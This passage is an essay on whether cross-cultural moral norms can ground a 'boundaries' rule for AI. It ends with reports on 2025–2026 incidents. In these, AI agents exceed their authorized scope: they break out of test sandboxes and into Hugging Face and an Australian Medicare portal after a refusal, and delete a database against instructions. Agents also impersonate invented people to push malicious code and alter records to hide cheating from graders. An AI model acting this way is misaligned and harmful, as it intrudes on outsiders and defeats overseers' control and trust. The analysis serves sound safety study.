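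Counting words also doesn't separate praise from blame, since a paragraph that admires a theft contains much the same words as one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs and found both. The Orokaiva of New Guinea use the word *igege* for moral prohibitions, including those against stealing a man's vegetables or canoe, taking over his fishing rights and borrowing his dog to hunt. But a Bedouin could be proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance. The one unfavourable judgement in the study of 60 societies was similar, since among the Chuuk of Micronesia stealing openly showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

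Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between property and bravery. They may well be right that nobody in these societies thinks property is worthless. But the owner still loses the cattle, and a side constraint against theft would be stricter than the norm many of these people hold.

Both studies also depend on what ethnographers happened to write down. An ethnographer who talked mostly to chiefs, for example, may have recorded the chiefs' view of who owned the land. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of coded ethnographies have unrepresentative samples, outdated coding schemes and gaps that aren't random. The sources for the study of 60 societies were published between 1704 and 2009, half of them by 1967.

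### Harm, revenge and the body

A rule against violating boundaries would protect people's bodies first, but neither study has a category for hurting people. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised this in a comment published with the study of 60 societies. He suspected that anyone who walked up to another person and punched them in the face would be in serious trouble in any community in the world.

Curry and colleagues replied that their theory predicts that people condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as an unprovoked attack, and approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment and self-defence. It also predicts that people see harm as morally neutral in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, which they say include some conflicts between groups. They said that testing these predictions would need more research. If they are right, the norm that people share is closer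 to "do not attack people you are supposed to cooperate with" than to "do not violate bodies".

The study's categories include violence that people approve of. It coded seeking revenge for an injury as returning favours, and going to war to defend your group as helping it. It also cites older surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Vengeance by a victim's relatives was considered legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38 of those. Such vengeance can fall on somebody who has done nothing. If a man kills his neighbour and the neighbour's brother then kills the man's cousin, the boundary rule treats the cousin's death as a violation like any other. Many societies with blood revenge also make no exception for accidental killings.

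Some people disagree in the other direction and think that consent isn't enough to open a boundary. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the study, mention the ban on selling one's own kidneys. They argue that if worries about pressure and exploitation are resolved, the remaining objection to such sales is that the human body has a sacred value that nobody may buy. The boundary rule would permit the operation if the seller freely agreed. Someone who believes that the body isn't its owner's to sell could still accept the rule as a minimum, but would want the AI to follow additional rules.

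### Personal space in 42 countries

Researchers can measure how much people disagree about where the boundary of personal space lies. Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, gave 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures, A and B, at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined that they were A and marked how close B could come while they still felt comfortable having a conversation. They answered for a stranger, an acquaintance and somebody close to them.

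The paper gives averages of about 135, 92 and 32 cm, but these may not be simple averages of the answers, because the same numbers appear in its statistical model as the baseline before any other factor is added. Countries differed significantly at all three distances. *The Independent's How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* called Argentinians the most "touchy-feely" nation.

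For each additional degree of average annual temperature, the preferred distance from strangers fell by 0.82 cm, while the preferred distance from close persons rose by 1.27 cm. If two otherwise similar countries differed by 20 degrees, people in the warmer one would keep strangers about 16 cm closer and loved ones about 25 cm further away. The differences therefore don't follow a simple scale from reserved to friendly, and a robot that had learned how far apart strangers stand in one country couldn't work out from this how closely to approach a married couple.

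These answers were preferences, and Sorokowska and colleagues point out that actual behaviour may differ. They also didn't tell participants whether B was a man or a woman. Some national samples were small, with 56 people in Romania and 68 in Canada. Preferences can also change quickly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people wanted more distance.

This is consistent with Critch, who places the boundary at the skin and treats personal space as a margin that custom adds. But it limits what people can agree on in advance. They can agree that an AI shouldn't push anyone, but a single required distance would annoy people in some countries and alarm them in others. The AI would have to learn what distance suits the place and preferably the person. That seems manageable because a mistake of 20 cm is easy to notice and correct, while mistakes about medicine or land are harder to undo.

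### Who consents for a patient

People can agree that a surgeon needs permission and still disagree about who may give it. In England, an adult who is able to make the decision can refuse treatment even if refusing means death, and relatives can't overrule them. China's Civil Code also requires doctors to inform patients and get their explicit consent. But if informing the patient is impossible or inappropriate, the doctor informs close relatives and gets their consent instead. The word "inappropriate" leaves room for a practice with a long history in many countries, in which the doctor tells the family about a cancer and the family decides what to tell the patient.

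In English law, Parliament and the courts have settled in advance that the patient's boundary takes precedence. Chinese law also puts the patient first by default, but it lets a doctor decide in a particular case that the family should take over.

Suppose an AI manages a hospital's records, and a daughter asks it not to tell her father that his operation is for cancer. Critch's definition allows a boundary around the father and another around the household, and whether the surgery respects the boundary depends on which one is used. If the boundary encloses the household, the daughter is one of the family's channels to the outside. The family learned the news through her and she signed the consent form, so nothing has bypassed its decision-making. If the boundary encloses only the father, the surgery changes his body without his having understood or decided anything.

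A doctor could try to settle this by asking the father who should decide. Many patients would happily leave the matter to a son or daughter, and the family's decision would then rest on the patient's own consent. This works if the doctor asks before there is a diagnosis to hide. After that, the father may guess from the question what his family wanted to spare him. Asking him also treats the decision as his to hand over, which people with a family-centred view deny. The compromise is sensible, but it puts the patient's boundary ahead of the family's.

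### Land and the ownership of people

The norm against stealing applies only once people know who owns what. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own things, whether men, women, children or chiefs. What people could own also varied, and included land, movable goods and, in the paper's words, "each other".

A norm of respect for property can therefore protect slavery. Where the law recognizes slaves as property, helping a slave escape counts as stealing from the owner. But if every person has a boundary, the owner violates the slave's. An AI that respected "boundaries" in general would have to be told whether persons or property come first. Almost everyone today would put the person first, but that ranking comes from a moral judgement that slaves and their allies had to fight for. It doesn't follow from the fact that 54 societies have a norm about property.

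Laws about land differ even between neighbouring countries. In Scotland, anyone may walk across most private land if they behave responsibly. In England, a walker who leaves the public paths and the areas of open access needs the owner's permission. A person or an AI-controlled robot could therefore cross similar fields in both countries and violate a boundary only in England. In each country, a legislature chose how to weigh the walker's freedom of movement against the owner's control.

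Sometimes people dispute whether there was an owner at all. Australian courts did not recognize the title to land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people had held before the British arrived until 1992, when the High Court ruled that such title could have survived colonization. The ruling did not change the people or their ties to the land. If boundaries are facts that an outsider can discover, as Critch holds, a careful outsider should have been able to find these boundaries long before 1992. But generations of officials either didn't find them or had reasons to ignore them.

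### States, groups and the people inside them

Critch gives a country's border as an example of a boundary, and the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another's territory. The difficult cases arise when a government attacks its own people. Carlsmith's view that preventing genocide can justify crossing a border has some official support. At a 2005 summit, the world's governments accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They said they were prepared to act together through the UN Security Council if peaceful means were inadequate and a state was manifestly failing to protect its people.

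In those four cases, the governments gave precedence to the people inside the border. But they left each decision to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. The council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011. It did not authorize NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and governments still disagree about whether the bombing was justified. So states could agree on the principle because they had not agreed on who would apply it when the council is divided. An AI under a side constraint could stay out of both wars, but a night-watchman AI would need to know who decides in such cases, and so would any AI that a government asked for help.

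The same conflict occurs within countries. Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who had married outsiders but not the children of women who had done so. Julia Martinez sued the community. Her children had grown up there, but they couldn't inherit her home and had no right to stay on the land after her death. In 1978, the US Supreme Court decided that federal courts could not hear her claim. It gave priority to the community's power to decide who belonged to it, partly because outside courts could weaken a people that had survived centuries of interference.

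Evidence about whole cultures helps little here, because the disagreement is between members of the same culture. Martinez and the leaders of her community could both have told an ethnographer that they respected the community's land. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how views differed within a society, so a norm that only the more powerful half supported would look like everyone's norm.

A rule protecting people's bodies would at least stop groups from using an AI to lock in members who want to leave, since locking someone in is a violation by davidad's test, whichever group does it. But the right to leave doesn't give a woman in Martinez's position what Martinez wanted, which was for her children to be able to stay. Deciding whether the children can stay means choosing between the group's boundary and the member's interests, or between two ideas of who is inside the group.

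### Following the boundaries in law

An AI could avoid taking sides in many of these disputes by following existing law, as miyazono suggested under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. It would cross fields in Scotland but keep to the paths in England. It could ask the patient in one country and, where the law allows, the family in another. Designers wouldn't have to decide which country's rules are better, and people who disagreed could still use the same system.

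It isn't always clear what following the law requires. Where two states claim the same territory, each may recognize a different owner of the same house. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a more basic problem: the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI isn't a person, so it is unclear how it could break the law at all. Designers could have the AI check whether a human would break the law by doing the same thing. That works for trespass and theft, but less well for acts that no human could perform, such as reading ten million people's private messages in an afternoon to find out what they have in common.

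Unjust laws are a more serious problem. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913 barred black people from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7% of the country. An AI that took its boundaries from this law would have treated a black family as trespassers on the land their grandparents had farmed. It might have refused to help them return, and if it enforced boundaries as well as respecting them, it would have helped to evict them.

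An AI could also make unjust boundaries last longer. People have often weakened bad laws by breaking them. In the United States before the Civil War, for example, free people hid escaped slaves in their homes and helped them reach Canada. Some officials also don't enforce laws they think are cruel. If AI systems come to do much of the work of guards, clerks and drivers, and none of them ever crosses a legal boundary, there will be fewer chances for this kind of disobedience.

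Designers could limit the damage by having the AI follow local law about property and membership but never kill, enslave or imprison people who had done no wrong, even if the law allowed it. This limit would have ruled out slave-catching, though not necessarily evictions under the land law of 1913, since an eviction needn't injure anyone. Someone would also have to decide what the limit covers and who has "done wrong", which again raises the question of what people of different cultures can agree on.

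### What kind of agreement is possible

The philosopher John Rawls called it an "overlapping consensus" when people with very different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only as long as neither side expects to win. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied the idea to AI. He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and needn't discover the one true morality. He discussed human rights as a candidate for such agreement worldwide.

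A rule that an AI must not kill people fits this model well. People can support it for different reasons without settling which of them is right. A Christian may support it because God made human beings in his image, a liberal because people have a right to run their own lives, and a Confucian because humane treatment of others is a central virtue.

However, their reasons also influence where they think the boundaries are. Someone who cares about the patient's right to make his own decisions will want the father to hear his diagnosis. Someone who thinks a good life consists largely of fulfilling family duties may want the daughter to carry that burden for him. David Wong, a philosopher who commented on the study of 60 societies, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while his later follower Xunzi taught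 that a son should follow what is right instead of his father. Both could agree that stealing sheep is wrong, but they would give different instructions to an AI that had seen the theft.

An overlapping consensus could therefore be deep but narrow. It could plausibly forbid an AI acting on its own initiative to kill, maim or enslave people, or to destroy what they need to live. Limiting the norm to AIs acting on their own initiative makes agreement easier than the evidence about revenge and raiding suggests. A raider who is proud of taking his enemy's cattle gains no honour if a machine takes them, and he has reason to fear a machine that might take his own. Governments that insist on their right to wage war may still want to forbid an AI to start one. The exceptions most people make to the norm are for themselves and their own side, so they do not cover an AI acting without anyone's authority.

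Once an AI acts on someone's instructions, those exceptions return, along with the disputes over families, land and states. People might at best agree on a procedure for handling these disputes, such as following local law where it meets a common minimum standard. Some would support this on principle, because they think communities should govern themselves. Others would accept it only because they can't impose their own view, and for them it would be the kind of truce Rawls had in mind. A truce can keep an AI out of trouble for a long time, but these people will want to change the AI's instructions as soon as they are strong enough.

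## Unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents (language models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own) entered the computer systems of several real organizations although nobody had told them to. Few people claim that machines have a right to do this, so these incidents test the boundary rule where people are most likely to agree on it. The companies and officials involved explained what went wrong in terms of scope, access and authorization, not Critch's or davidad's definitions, so calling the incidents boundary violations is an interpretation.

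In a smaller case a year earlier, in July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. That agent was working on its own user's project, whereas the agents of 2026 entered the systems of outsiders.

### Whose systems the agents entered

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In Critch's terms, this was infiltration, because the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and also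 exfiltration, because they took private files that the company had not sent out. The agents also used accounts belonging to individual users of Hugging Face and other services.

Hugging Face objected to the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had contacted law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quotes an employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's complaint can't have depended on the motive, because the company didn't know the motive when it complained.

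OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations. The models' task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the tests.

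In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 took credentials from a security company it hadn't known existed. A research model broke into a third organization's application.

The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic made the first assessment itself. It called the access unauthorized, but considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had some reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. Under Critch's formulas, such a mistaken belief doesn't change whether a violation took place. It does affect how much to blame the model and what to repair.

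Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. It had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring to the extent that Claude can recognize such violations, but some Claude models had failed to recognize their own while committing them.

The agent in the Australian case was researching medical spending for OpenAI, not taking a hacking test. In June 2026, after the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

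Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", although he described the portal as non-sensitive. His reason, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, was that the site's blocks had told the agent "no" and the agent had found a way around them. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" and that the impact was relatively minor.

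The visits by OpenAI's agents to three other Australian websites seemed entirely normal to Marles, because the agents had read only public information there. As far as he knew, the agents were looking for the same sort of facts on all four sites, so his judgment of each visit depended on whether they had kept to public information.

He may have been too generous about one of the sites. A timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Medicare. Critch's formulas would score a failed attempt near zero because hardly anything got in or out, but anyone deciding whether to trust the agent would still want to know about it.

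### Agreement about the verdict

The companies that ran the agents broadly agreed with the people whose systems the agents had entered. OpenAI apologized to Australians and said its models "took actions we did not intend". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* describes a parliamentary hearing at which the committee's chair called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable" and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner.

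Nobody needed a theory of human values to reach these verdicts. In the Medicare case, Albanese objected because the agent had proceeded despite a refusal. He would have had little to object to if he had judged the agent only by its effects on people's welfare, since there was hardly any harm and the research might even have been useful.

That supports the claim that people can recognize a boundary violation without agreeing on much else. But computer systems are an easy case, because their permissions are recorded and most countries have laws against breaking into them. The people who condemned the agents may have been thinking more about those laws, or their fear of losing control of AI, than about boundaries as such. They also disagreed about how serious the incidents were. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese was especially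 disappointed by OpenAI's delay in telling his government.

The absence of complaints is poor evidence that an AI respects boundaries if its violations leave no damage that the owners would notice, because owners can object only to violations they know about. OpenAI's security team had a record of the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not email the agency about it until 10 September, and the agency's staff did not check that inbox for almost 36 hours. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

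### How often agents attack outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often AI agents take unauthorized actions. It got its first figures by accident in July 2026, while comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them across 122 runs. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

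According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are rough because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

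In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

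Critch's formulas fit this case less well than they fit a break-in. The invented reviewers reached the maintainer through ordinary messages, so the maintainer's own boundary was intact. If the trick had worked, the code would have entered the project with the maintainer's approval. That would count as a violation only under a boundary protocol that treats consent obtained by deception as void.

The software developer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets, given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. Those conditions explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they tried. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, partly because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

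AISI then built a test without real victims, in which even the internet was simulated. It used this to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release, again without classifiers. Astra completed an attack on software outside the task in 29.2% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra occasionally completed such an attack even when stricter instructions limited the task to a list of local systems.

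The test's main weakness is that the models may have noticed that their surroundings were fake, which could bias the result in either direction. An agent that believes no real people are involved may attack more freely, and one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better.

OpenAI reports that in its own alignment tests, Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This and AISI's finding could both be true, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one area. Suppose an older model breaks each of ten kinds of restriction 6% of the time. If a newer model breaks nine of them 1% of the time and the tenth, a ban on attacking outsiders, 29% of the time, its average is (9 × 1 + 29) / 10 = 3.8%, even though it attacks outsiders nearly five times as often. AISI had designed its test around earlier incidents, so it tested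 situations where violations were likely. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Language models have learned a lot about what people value, and several of these agents seem to have known that their actions were wrong, or would be if the target was real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be an attack on the real internet and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the company was real but didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the company must still be part of the exercise.

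OpenAI's investigators also found that some of the company's models tried to erase or alter the records of their work to keep the automated grader from detecting that they had cheated. This aim was explicit in the models' reasoning. A model that hides how it got an answer has presumably understood that the grader would not accept the method.

OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there. It received a reward, as it would have for an honest solution, and rewards make a model more likely to act similarly again. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

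Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test that led the agents to Hugging Face had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they traded information and stolen credentials. An agent that isn't allowed to give up and can't succeed by permitted means has only unauthorized means left, and it justifies them by their usefulness for the task.

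Instructions and supervision can help a great deal. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. If an agent had done this in 10% of runs before, it would now do it in fewer than 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of violations in a million runs. The figure comes from the developer and concerns one test, and the models' underlying inclination may not have changed.

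It isn't clear whether newer models behave better. Anthropic's research model, the most recent of its three, stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner. Anthropic cautions that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. AISI's simulation was closer to a controlled comparison, and in it the newest of OpenAI's models did worst.

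### What the developers' rules ask for

Both companies had written rules about this before the incidents. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has had a section on the scope of an agent's autonomy since September 2025. It requires an agent to work within limits agreed with its user or developer. These limits cover which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask.

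The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists staying within what one has been asked and authorized to do among the standards of a good professional. It also tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, as Mythos 5 mistakenly did.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats staying within scope as a minimal rule that would be enough for safety. In OpenAI's Model Spec, it is one of many requirements, alongside honesty and the handling of dangerous information. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to weigh it with other values, though safety and human oversight should generally come first. The constitution also has a short list of things Claude must never do. The list includes helping with seriously damaging cyberattacks, but acting outside scope is not on it. These prohibitions are side constraints,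 because they limit only Claude's own conduct and don't require it to prevent attacks by others.

An agent can also exceed its authorized scope without violating a boundary. For example, it can look up test answers on a public website without entering anyone's system. AISI has found cheating in all its tests of cyber skills, and much of it may be similarly harmless. An agent that reads a stranger's private email at its user's request stays within its scope but violates the stranger's boundary, because the boundary rule requires the owner's permission. The constitution partly covers this case, since it includes an instruction that Claude not harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf.

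### Permissions that somebody has to set

In the Anthropic incidents, the models had permission from their operators but not from the company that owned the systems. Anthropic and Irregular could authorize an attack on a company they had made up, but they couldn't consent on behalf of a real company with the same name. To tell the two companies apart, the models had to know which systems were real and who owned them, and they had been given false information about both.

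Anthropic's instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden data. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone online if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Adding such a list is easy and worthwhile, but AISI's experience with Astra suggests that it isn't always enough.

Asking for permission isn't enough either. Astra often asked before it attacked, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A stricter agent would treat anything short of a clear yes as a no. It would also get stuck more often, and operators who leave an agent to work overnight don't want it to stop at the first question. Even a clear yes from AISI would not have been consent from the owners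 of the software.

The people overseeing AI agents can also misjudge warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff traced suspicious activity to agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

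Setup errors continued after the summer. In a later AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the test measured their skill at it, not their restraint. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended. This time AISI had disabled internet access, so the models couldn't use the extra access to reach outsiders.
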